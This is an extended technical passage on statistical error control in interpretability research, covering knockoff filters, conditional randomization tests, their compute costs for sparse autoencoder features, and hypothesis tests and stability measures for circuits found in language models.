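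A researcher can use synthetic labels to test the whole procedure, including the choice of W. She keeps the real activations, generates labels from features she has chosen, and counts how many other features the filter selects. Gimenez and colleagues used synthetic labels on three real datasets but could measure only power, because the FDR is an average over new samples and they could not draw any. An interpretability researcher can run the model on new sentences, so she can measure both power and the FDR.

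The result applies only to labels like the ones she generates. In the example with A and B, labels that rise in proportion to A would reveal no problem because B is uncorrelated with A, but the real labels depend on A² and would make B a false discovery almost every time. She should therefore generate labels in several ways, including with thresholds and interactions between features. She could also generate them from a flexible model fitted to the real labels, though they would lack any pattern the model failed to learn.

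## What modelling the conditionals of activations costs

A test can have almost no power even with a perfect conditional sampler. If the other features nearly determine the one under test, every draw is close to the real value, so the test has little difference to detect. Sampling can also take more compute than running the network.

### When the other features nearly determine the value

Li and Janson point out that you can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that the network would almost never produce. Optimal ablation doesn't need realistic combinations, but a conditional test does, so its sampler must either return nearly the original value or be inaccurate.

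SAE features have the same problem. Layer 3 of Pythia-70M has 512 activations, from which the SAE computes 32,768 features. In a standard SAE, an active feature is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant, so its value gives one linear equation for them. With 512 independent equations, we could solve for the activations and compute every other feature exactly. Usually far fewer features are active, but each inactive one also restricts the values the activations can take, because its sum must be zero or less. Once the other 32,767 features are known, a feature's value may be able to vary very little.

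Before testing any features, a researcher can estimate how many more inputs she will need because the features are correlated. She predicts each feature from the others on new inputs and records R², the share of its variance that the prediction explains. In a linear model, the number of inputs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − R²). If two features have a correlation of 0.99, R² is 0.98, and testing either one takes about 50 times as many inputs as testing a feature unrelated to the others. At an R² of 0.999, it takes 1,000 times as many.

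Knockoffs have the same difficulty. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.99, the equicorrelated construction, which gives every feature the same s, allows at most s = 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. Each knockoff then has a correlation of 1 − s = 0.98 with its original. Suppose the label is 0.1 times the first feature plus noise with variance 1. With 4,096 inputs, the feature's association with the label is about 6.4 standard errors from zero. But the gap between that association and the knockoff's is only about 0.64 standard errors, so the feature has a stronger association than its knockoff about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for an irrelevant feature.

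A single pair of duplicate features can make knockoffs throughout a study nearly identical to their originals. Enkhbayar sets s to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, after adding 0.002 to every variance for numerical stability. If just two of the 512 features were exact copies of each other, s would be 0.004 for all of them, and any feature with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.996 with its knockoff.

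### Knockoffs that look good and have no power

The usual aim has been to make each knockoff as weakly correlated with its original as possible. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, show that this can backfire. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. The equicorrelated construction then allows s = 1, so each knockoff is completely uncorrelated with its original, which seems ideal. However, the construction also forces

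X₁ + X̃₁ = X₂ + X̃₂,

and the same for every other pair. It follows that X₁ − X₂ = X̃₂ − X̃₁. If the label depends on X₁ − X₂, the two knockoffs predict it exactly as well as the two features do, and no amount of data can settle which pair is responsible. Both features get a large W with an arbitrary sign. The large negative values also raise the estimated number of false discoveries, which makes it harder for the filter to select anything else.

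With many features, there are many subsets whose coefficients nearly cancel in this way. Spector and Janson prove that if all pairs of normal features have the same correlation, of 0.5 or more, and the coefficients are random numbers centred on zero, power tends to zero as the number of features grows. This holds for almost any importance statistic, unless the number of rows grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of features. Real activations won't be equally correlated, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but Spector and Janson also found large losses of power in simulations with several other patterns of correlation.

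"Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability" proposes choosing knockoffs that make each feature hard to reconstruct from the other features and all the knockoffs. One version minimizes the sum of 1/Var(Xⱼ | other features, all knockoffs) over the features. For the pair with a correlation of 0.99, this lowers s from 0.02 to about 0.012. The correlation between each feature and its knockoff rises slightly, from 0.98 to 0.988. But the correlation between X₁ − X₂ and X̃₁ − X̃₂ goes from −1 to about −0.17, so the knockoffs no longer explain an effect of X₁ − X₂ as well as the features do.

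In their simulations, these knockoffs often had far more power than the standard ones and never had much less. The null hypothesis and the FDR guarantee stay the same, so researchers who use normal knockoffs have little reason not to switch. But the method can't add information, so the first feature still varies very little once the second is known. The proof that these knockoffs minimize estimation error also covers only normal features, a linear response and ordinary regression coefficients.

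### Remedies that change the claim

Testing groups of features helps more with near-copies. The null hypothesis is then that the label is independent of the whole group given the features outside it. If the two near-copies form a group and there are no other features, their knockoffs can be a fresh pair of values, drawn independently of the original pair, with the same correlation of 0.99. The real group is then easy to tell from its knockoff.

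However, rejecting this null shows only that at least one member of the group matters. The FDR now applies to groups, so a group of 20 features with one relevant member is a true discovery, even though the other 19 are irrelevant. Enkhbayar suggests selecting groups first and then refining the selection within them, but the second step requires comparing near-copies again, and that comparison had no power.

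Researchers can also condition on fewer variables. Li and Janson cite earlier work on images that redraws a pixel given only the patch around it instead of the whole image. Teneggi and Sulam condition on about 20 concepts, and they warn that learning a conditional generative model for many inputs may take a lot of computation. If the list contains no near-copy of a feature, that feature can still vary when the others are held fixed, so the test regains power. But the researcher can then claim only that the feature adds information beyond the others on the list.

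Some researchers avoid conditional draws. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) train one network to select the important features of each input and another to make predictions from them. They show that conditional draws would stop the two networks from passing information through the pattern of replaced values, but they draw each replacement from the feature's marginal distribution because accurate conditional sampling is "non-trivial". They found no such leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. This supports the choice for their purpose, but a test with these draws is a form of resample ablation and lacks the CRT's guarantee.

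### A budget for rerunning the network

Suppose a researcher tests 512 features on 4,096 inputs, and her statistic is the network's average log-probability for the correct answer. Each time she redraws a feature's values, she has to run the network on every input with the new values in place. Redrawing each feature once therefore takes 512 × 4,096 forward passes, or about 2.1 million.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can report a single feature only if its p-value is at most 0.1/512, which takes at least 5,119 draws. When it reports 129 features, their p-values can be as large as 0.1 × 129/512, or about 0.0252, and 39 draws are enough.

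| Procedure | Draws per feature | Forward passes | Fewest features it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg, one discovery | 5,119 | 10.7 billion | 1 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 129 discoveries | 39 | 82 million | 128 |
| Sequential CRT | 9 | 19 million | 2 |
| One draw with the knockoff+ threshold | 1 | 2.1 million | 10 |

The 39 draws in the second row save computation, but with so few, the procedure must report at least 128 features or none, and each of those features must score higher than all 39 of its copies. A researcher who doesn't know in advance that a quarter of her features matter would need many more draws.

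If the inputs average 25 tokens and a GPU sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the 10.7 billion passes take roughly four days for Pythia-70M and 16 months for a model with 8 billion parameters. For the larger model, 82 million passes take about four days and 2.1 million take a little over two hours. Storing the activations from the layers before the replacement would save some of this time.

Ablating every feature with one fixed replacement value also takes about 2.1 million passes. A paired test computes its p-values from the variation between inputs, with no further passes. Using Benjamini-Hochberg with conditional draws therefore takes between 39 and 5,119 times as many passes as testing the ablation effects, plus the computation for the draws themselves.

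The sequential CRT in the third row is a compromise that needs less computation. Li and Candès (2021) designed it in *Deploying the Conditional Randomization Test in High Multiplicity Problems* to work without very small p-values. In the version with nine draws, a feature succeeds if its real statistic exceeds those of all nine copies, which happens about one time in ten for an irrelevant feature. The researcher orders the features from most to least promising and counts successes and failures down the list. Since irrelevant features fail about nine times for each success, (1 + failures)/9 estimates the number of false successes. She finds the furthest point in the list where this estimate is at most 10% of the successes, and reports the features that succeeded up to that point.

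If only eight features matter, and they come first and all succeed, this procedure can report them. Knockoff+ usually can't, because at q = 0.1 it reports nothing unless it can select at least ten features.

The order must not reveal which features succeeded. Li and Candès suggest ranking each feature by the highest of its ten statistics, whether it came from the real column or a copy. In their simulations, the FDR stayed around the 10% target. The procedure had more power than knockoffs when 20 variables were relevant and about the same when 50 were.

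The theoretical guarantees are weaker than the simulation results. An exact guarantee requires independent p-values, which CRT p-values generally aren't. If the null p-values are exchangeable and the order is fixed in advance, the FDR is at most 19% for these settings. With arbitrary dependence among 512 features, the bound exceeds 100%.

The method in the last row takes the fewest passes, but like Burns and colleagues' one-shot test, it has a guarantee only for independent features. Its result also depends partly on a single random draw. The researcher can reduce this dependence by combining many runs, as *Network knockoffs* (2026) describes for knockoffs. Fifty runs would take about 105 million passes, more than the test with 39 draws.

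### Tests on recorded activations

None of this applies to tests like Enkhbayar's, which use only recorded activations. The researcher runs the network once on each of 4,096 inputs and saves a table of about 2.1 million numbers. The rest of the test is sampling and regression on that table.

Like Zhong and colleagues, Li and Candès save further time by putting the real column and all its copies into one regression, so they fit one model per feature instead of ten. With 300 rows and 300 variables, this cut the time for a lasso from 694 to 89 seconds. With 500 rows, 200 variables and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, the time fell from 2,811 to 248 seconds. A test on the network itself can't use this method, because the network has only one place to put each feature.

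To make a claim about mechanism, however, the researcher would still have to intervene on the features that such a test selects. With one replacement for each of 129 features, that takes about 528,000 more passes.

### Comparing the samplers

Fitting a normal distribution takes the least computation, but it describes sparse features poorly. If the data has more rows than features, the researcher can factorize one covariance matrix and then draw any number of sets of knockoffs.

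Gimenez and colleagues fit a mixture of normal distributions instead. For each row, they sample a component according to the probability that the row came from it, then use that component's normal distribution to sample a knockoff. But each component needs its own covariance matrix. If ten components are equally common, each accounts for about 410 of the 4,096 inputs, fewer than the 512 features, so the researcher would need more unlabelled inputs or simpler covariance matrices.

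Deep generative models can represent more complicated distributions. Several recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data through many small denoising steps. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates knockoffs with a six-layer transformer and 1,000 denoising steps. The paper tests this method on 1,000 rows of simulated activity for 50 genes, five of which affect the outcome, with a target FDR of 20%. In one complicated setting with a strong signal, the method found nearly all the relevant genes with an FDR below 5%, while an older method based on autoencoders found around half.

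However, Ge and Lu's algorithm starts each knockoff from pure noise and never uses the row it is meant to accompany, except in a final step that matches the overall distribution of each column. The resulting row is realistic but unrelated to the original, much like the shuffled rows that failed in Barber and Candès's simulation. An unrelated row can satisfy the swap condition only if the features are independent of one another, although Ge and Lu argue that the condition holds approximately. The low FDRs in their simulations may therefore not carry over to other data.

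Selections also varied a lot between runs in their experiment on real data. They analysed mouse immune cells 100 times, splitting the data at random each time. Each run selected seven or eight of 50 genes, but only three genes were selected in more than half of the runs.

*Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2024) and *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) do use the remaining variables. They train diffusion models to draw one variable given the others, then use the draws in a CRT. This is the right distribution for the test, but sampling from it takes a lot of compute when there are many features. A test with 39 draws for each of 512 features on 4,096 inputs needs 82 million draws, or 82 billion runs of the sampler at 1,000 denoising steps per draw. With a sampler the size of Ge and Lu's, which has as many layers as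 Pythia-70M, the sampling would take far more compute than running the language model.

Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods need no training. They find rows that resemble the current one on all the other variables and take the missing value from them. This works with few variables but breaks down with many. With 20 independent, normal features, the nearest of 4,096 rows is about 55% as far away as a typical row. With 512, it is about 91% as far away, so it is hardly more similar to the current row than one picked at random. Real activations have more structure, which should help, but Teneggi and Sulam's results with 20 concepts are no evidence that the method would work for hundreds of features.

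TabPFN also needs no new training, but Salem fits a separate conditional model for each feature and must predict the label again for every draw. Salem estimates that the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to (n² + p²)(K + 1), for n rows, p features and K draws. With 4,096 rows and 512 features, n² + p² is about 17 million. Also, if a rare feature has much less than a 1 in 200 chance of firing given the others, all 200 of Salem's predicted quantiles may be zero. The copies then never fire, and the test can mistake the real feature's activity for a signal.

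| Sampler | Data it needs | Main cost | Evidence closest to SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | More rows than features | One matrix factorization | 512 SAE features, with the true FDR unknown |
| Normal mixture | More rows than features in each component | One factorization per component | 30 simulated features, with an FDR near the target |
| Diffusion | Enough rows to train a neural network | Training, then hundreds of steps per draw | 50 simulated genes, with knockoffs unrelated to their rows |
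| Nearest neighbours and kernels | Similar rows for every input | A search through the data | About 20 concepts in image models |
| TabPFN | A table small enough for the model to process | A separate model for each feature | At most 20 simulated features |

For a few hundred features, a mixture model fitted to a large unlabelled sample looks like the most sensible next step. It needs little enough compute to run many times, and the researcher can check it with swap tests and synthetic labels. Diffusion models may work better, but none of these studies has shown that they control the FDR on SAE activations.

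### What a full SAE would require

With Benjamini-Hochberg, the number of forward passes needed to find a single feature grows with the square of the number of features, because there are more features to test and each needs more draws. For all 32,768 features of Enkhbayar's SAE, one discovery requires 327,679 draws per feature, or about 44 trillion forward passes on 4,096 inputs. A list of 129 discoveries requires about 341 billion passes, and even a single draw per feature requires 134 million.

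Sparsity makes this more feasible. If a feature is zero on an input and its redrawn value is also zero, there is no need to run the network. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, at most about 2% of the draws change anything. If all the features were that sparse, the 341 billion passes would fall to fewer than 7 billion. Sparsity also reduces the passes needed for zero ablation, which requires rerunning only the inputs on which the feature fires.

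The sampler is harder to scale. A covariance matrix for 32,768 features has about 537 million distinct entries. Storing and factorizing it is feasible, but estimating it well requires a lot of text, because two features that each fire on one sentence in 10,000 would fire together by chance only once in 100 million sentences. Ge and Lu's transformer compares every feature with every other, so going from 512 to 32,768 features would multiply that part of the computation by 4,096. For problems with far more than 1,000 features, they suggest more efficient forms of attention as future work.

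Shortlisting can reduce the number of tests without reducing the number of variables each test conditions on. Suppose the researcher uses separate inputs to choose 100 candidates. The CRT needs the conditional distributions of only those 100 features, whereas knockoffs for the full SAE need the joint distribution of all 32,768. To make even one discovery among the 100, she needs 999 draws per feature, or about 409 million passes in total before any reduction from sparsity. She would still have to model each candidate given the 32,767 other features, which probably determine its value almost completely.

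## Testing whole circuits

A circuit is a claim about many components and connections working together, so an error rate for single features doesn't automatically apply to it. Suppose a mechanism consists of ten connections in a row, and independent tests detect each one with 80% power. The researcher finds the complete chain only about 11% of the time, and a chain with a missing link may not perform the task at all. The false discovery rate doesn't reflect missed connections because it measures only the expected share of reported connections that are false.

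Whether a connection matters also depends on which other connections are intact. The backup heads in the IOI circuit do little until the name mover heads are knocked out, so a null hypothesis about a connection into a backup head has to specify the state of the rest of the network.

Finally, researchers usually find a circuit by searching for one that scores well on their prompts. The usual graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, which form 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subsets, so correcting for every circuit the search might have returned is infeasible.

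Data splitting works for circuits as it does for features. Once the search is over, the researcher has a single circuit, which she can test on new prompts at the 5% level with no correction. With 200 new prompts, for example, she can claim that the circuit gives the model's answer more than 90% of the time if it does so on at least 188 of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, split their data this way, extracting circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and measuring their effects on 200 others.

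### Five tests for a circuit someone has already found

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes five tests and applies them to six published circuits. Two of the circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. The induction and docstring circuits come from small trained transformers, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

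Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit, and a circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's chance of scoring higher is between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the network should be useless without it. The null hypothesis is that the score of the network without the circuit is independent of the full model's score. The test shuffles one set of scores and recomputes a general measure of dependence, called HSIC.
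- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should be necessary. The null hypothesis for each one is that removing it changes the score by more than removing an unnecessary connection does, at least 90% of the time.

The minimality test needs examples of unnecessary connections. Nobody knows which connections in the circuit are unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues add some. They "inflate" the circuit with a random path from input to output that contains at least one new connection, then remove one of the new connections and record the average absolute change in the score. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to build a reference distribution. If the test rejects the null hypothesis for any original connection after a Bonferroni correction, the circuit is not minimal.

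| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | – | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Tracr, proportion | – | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (0.669) | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail (0.000) | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (0.01) | unclear |

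The paper marks these results with ticks and crosses. A tick means that the test retained the null hypothesis, although the caption says it means rejection. The induction circuit gets a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, the IOI circuit gets a cross with a p-value of 0.01, and the text counts retaining the null as passing. Shi and colleagues' NeurIPS version has the same caption. It is less clear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text says it does, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections differ significantly from the reference connections.

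A circuit passes when the test fails to reject, so a weak test is easier to pass. With six prompts, a circuit that did worse than the model on every one would still pass the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.051. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences. This matters most for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test with an HSIC of 0.001. The IOI and docstring circuits had the same HSIC to three decimal places, but both failed. HSIC values from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the induction dataset had only 40 sequences, so low power may partly explain the pass.

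The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis, so that the test assumes the circuit is inadequate unless the data show otherwise. A researcher would then need about 75 prompts to show that the circuit's chance of beating the model is between 40% and 60%, even if the circuit won on exactly half of them. Asiaee's test of 13 IOI heads already uses this kind of null, since the heads pass only if the data rule out a recovery below 90%.

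Two of the null hypotheses are also questionable. Taken literally, the equivalence test would reject a perfect copy of the model, because the copy never scores strictly higher than the model. Shi and colleagues couldn't apply the test to the Tracr circuits for this reason, and they count them as passing by design. The independence test can be confounded. If the full model and the network without the circuit both give higher scores to common names, their IOI scores will be correlated even if the second network can't identify the indirect object.

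The most useful practical finding came from the minimality test, which let Shi and colleagues remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Low power is less of a worry here because adding reference connections takes little compute. But the result depends on the added paths being unnecessary. If some of them help with the task, the reference effects are too large, and necessary connections can look dispensable. If the reference effects are all close to zero, as they were for the docstring circuit, a connection with a tiny effect can look necessary. And if two connections duplicate each other, both may look unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them.

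### Comparisons with random circuits

A circuit passes the other two tests only if the null hypothesis is rejected. The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, and its null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of all such circuits. Rejecting this at the 5% level requires the circuit to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%.

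This is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a task needs 30 particular connections, and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9. Only about 4% of random circuits would include all 30, so any circuit that did would beat about 96% of them, however many unnecessary connections it also had. The comparison is also uneven because the circuit being tested was selected by a search and the random circuits were not. A stronger baseline would be the best circuit that the same search finds in a network with random weights, in the spirit of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

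The partial necessity test checks whether knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole network.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This happened with counterfactual ablation but not with zero ablation. They suspect artefacts of the dataset. Another possible reason is what Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing every activation makes the network process the edited prompt consistently, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations gives it a contradictory mixture of two prompts. In either case, a large knockout effect is weak evidence that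 a circuit is complete or correct.

### Causal scrubbing as a conditional test

Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed claim, about what each part of a circuit represents. In the earlier example, unit A is supposed to detect whether the first number in a list is above 3, and the algorithm swaps A's activations only between inputs with the same answer. This is already conditional resampling on a two-valued variable, so the researcher can draw from real inputs without modelling the activations.

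Redwood Research doesn't compute a p-value from these draws. The test below is an original derivation, but it relies only on the exchangeability argument behind the conditional randomization test (CRT). Let F be the hypothesised feature and Y the network's output or the label. The null hypothesis is that A's activation is independent of Y given F.

1. Run the network once on each input, and record A, F and Y.
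2. Group the inputs by their value of F.
3. Shuffle the recorded values of A within each group, and recompute any statistic that relates A to Y.
4. Repeat K times, and compute the p-value from the rank of the real statistic, as in the CRT.

As in the CRT, the p-value is exact at any sample size if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But F must match exactly within each group. If the researcher sorts a continuous feature into bins, A may still vary with F inside a bin, and the test can reject a true null hypothesis.

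Causal scrubbing doesn't stop at recorded values. It puts the swapped activation into the network and reruns the later layers, which tests a different null hypothesis. To see this, let F be 0 or 1, and let z be a small number between −0.1 and 0.1 that varies between inputs. Unit A equals F + z and unit B equals z. Two networks could use these units as follows:

| How the network computes its output | Is A associated with the output, given F? | Does swapping A between matching inputs change the output? |
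|---|---|---|
| Round A to the nearest whole number and add B, giving F + z | yes | no |
| Subtract B from A, giving F | no | yes |

The first network uses A only to determine F, so the hypothesis is correct. Given enough data, the test on recorded activations will still reject it, because z also reaches the output through B. The second network uses the z in A to cancel the z in B, and the hypothesis leaves out this cancellation. Swapping activations reveals the cancellation by disrupting it, but no test of association can detect it, because the output is constant once F is known.

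The second network also shows that causal scrubbing conditions on less than the CRT does. Matching inputs have the same F but not the same B, so the swap can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. An exact test for the effect of a swap would have to preserve A's relation to everything else the network reads. A researcher can instead treat the change in loss as an ablation effect and test whether its average exceeds a stated minimum. The replacement activations should come from a separate set of inputs; otherwise, the effects on different inputs share data and are not independent.

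Both procedures lose power when few inputs match. Eight inputs in two groups of four have 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. The same inputs in four pairs have only 16 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.06. If every input is alone in its group, the p-value is always 1. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness, because an input without a match keeps its own activation and the scrubbed network reproduces the original output.

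A hypothesis can therefore score better just by becoming more specific. With 4,096 inputs and ten independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, about four inputs share each combination of feature values. With 20 such features, only about 0.4% of inputs have a match. A researcher should report how many inputs had matches. If she controls the prompt templates, she can also write matching inputs.

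### Error control for a map of the whole network

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies FDR control to connections without running any prompts to select them. The method uses the weights to measure how closely the directions that one component writes to match the directions that another reads from. For a write matrix W and a read matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

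where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the two sets of directions had a random orientation relative to each other, C² would average exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions they share (768 in GPT-2 small). The variance is also known exactly, so each pair of components gets a z-score.

In GPT-2 small, 47% of attention head pairs have a z-score of at least 2, averaged over three ways in which one head can influence another. Only 2–3% of pairs do in networks with random weights, so the calculation is sound. But the null hypothesis is that the weights are random, and training is supposed to make them non-random, so rejecting it for nearly half of all pairs doesn't identify the important connections.

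Wang therefore switches to an empirical null, which compares each pair's coefficient with those of other pairs that have the same connection type and number of layers between them. The comparison uses the median and a robust estimate of the standard deviation. A normal distribution then gives the p-values, and Benjamini-Hochberg at a 5% target selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections, or 3.7%. The cut-off averages about 2.9 standard deviations above the median.

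The 5% now has a different meaning, because a false discovery is a connection whose coupling is typical of its kind, even if the model uses it. The guarantee depends on typical coefficients being normally distributed. C can't be negative, and if its distribution has a long upper tail, typical pairs will pass the cut-off too often. The p-values are also dependent on each other, since every head appears in many pairs.

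To check the map, Wang divided the heads into communities and ablated the one that contained all five known induction heads. Setting its 30 heads to their average outputs removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random sets matched by layer. Five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6, but the gap is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that the five induction heads alone account for 60.8%. To show that the other 25 heads belong with them, Wang should have used controls that combined those five heads with 25 random ones.

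### Circuits that pass the tests and still disagree

Error control can establish that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but many different circuits may do so. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. More prompts or a stricter cut-off wouldn't eliminate any of the 85, because they make no errors.

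They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, intervening on the internal activations to check each match. Two candidate algorithms had a total of 159 perfect matches. Interventions can distinguish between some tied candidates, such as two duplicate components, but here many explanations had perfect scores on interventions.

These are toy networks, and larger models might be more constrained. The number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. But it rose steeply with network size, and the last few layers of a digit classifier contained 3,209 valid circuits. When several circuits are equally good, it isn't clear what a "false" connection is, so the FDR of a list of connections is undefined until the researcher specifies a null hypothesis for each one.

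In later work on variance, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in language models are unstable. Circuits found on resampled datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the search returned Greater-Than circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so a faithfulness test would give little reason to prefer one over the other. Two IOI circuits shared only one connection, but their answers differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, so the small overlap may only show that failed searches return different circuits.

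Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8. Sheng and Fu (2026) show why such a threshold needs a baseline in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Repeated searches of the same model gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, which looks stable, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

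Sheng and Fu found an even larger artefact when they compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The index for the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the model. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.028. For groups of connections, the index was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline (p = 0.32). Sheng and Fu warn that failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't show that two things are equivalent, a problem that also affects Shi and colleagues' idealised tests.

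A stable circuit may also not be very specific to its task. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. Ablating these parts usually did more damage than ablating random parts. But for circuits found with one standard search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

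Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. The difference between a task's own circuit and another task's was 29.4 points, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit. Circuits made of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results.

The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average similarity index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks. A test against random components, such as Shi and colleagues' partial necessity test, can't detect this. Circuits for other tasks would be a better control, since they would show whether the damage from removing a circuit is specific to its task.

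### Could knockoffs select connections?

Nobody in this literature has built a knockoff filter for the connections of a circuit, and one based on recorded activations can't work. In the usual graph, a component sends the same output to every later component it connects to. GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections therefore carry only 157 different signals, from 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the input. If 200 later components receive a head's output, the recorded data contain 200 identical columns. Each column is determined by the others, so a valid knockoff has to be an exact copy and the filter selects no connections.

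Grouping all the connections from one sender removes the duplicates, but the test then applies to the sender as a whole rather than to its individual connections. To find out which receiver uses the signal, a researcher has to intervene on one connection at a time.

She could adapt Burns and colleagues' one-shot test to those interventions by subtracting a control connection's effect from each connection's effect and applying the knockoff+ threshold to the differences. The guarantee would again hold only if the signs of the differences for irrelevant connections behaved like independent fair coin flips.

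The random connections in Shi and colleagues' inflated circuits don't meet this condition. If they tend to span more layers than the candidates, and long connections have smaller effects, irrelevant candidates will win too often. Matching by connection type and number of layers, as Wang does, would help. But connections from the same sender, measured on the same prompts, would still have related effects, so the signs would not be independent. Tracr networks would be a poor place to check the error rate, because their irrelevant connections have no effect and would produce only ties.

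The e-BH procedure does not need matched controls or independent signs. To report 100 of the 32,491 connections at an FDR of 10%, it requires an e-value of at least 3,249 for each. However, each test would measure a connection's effect with the rest of the network intact, so the list could omit the backup heads. The researcher would have to test the selected connections together, on new prompts, before calling them a circuit.
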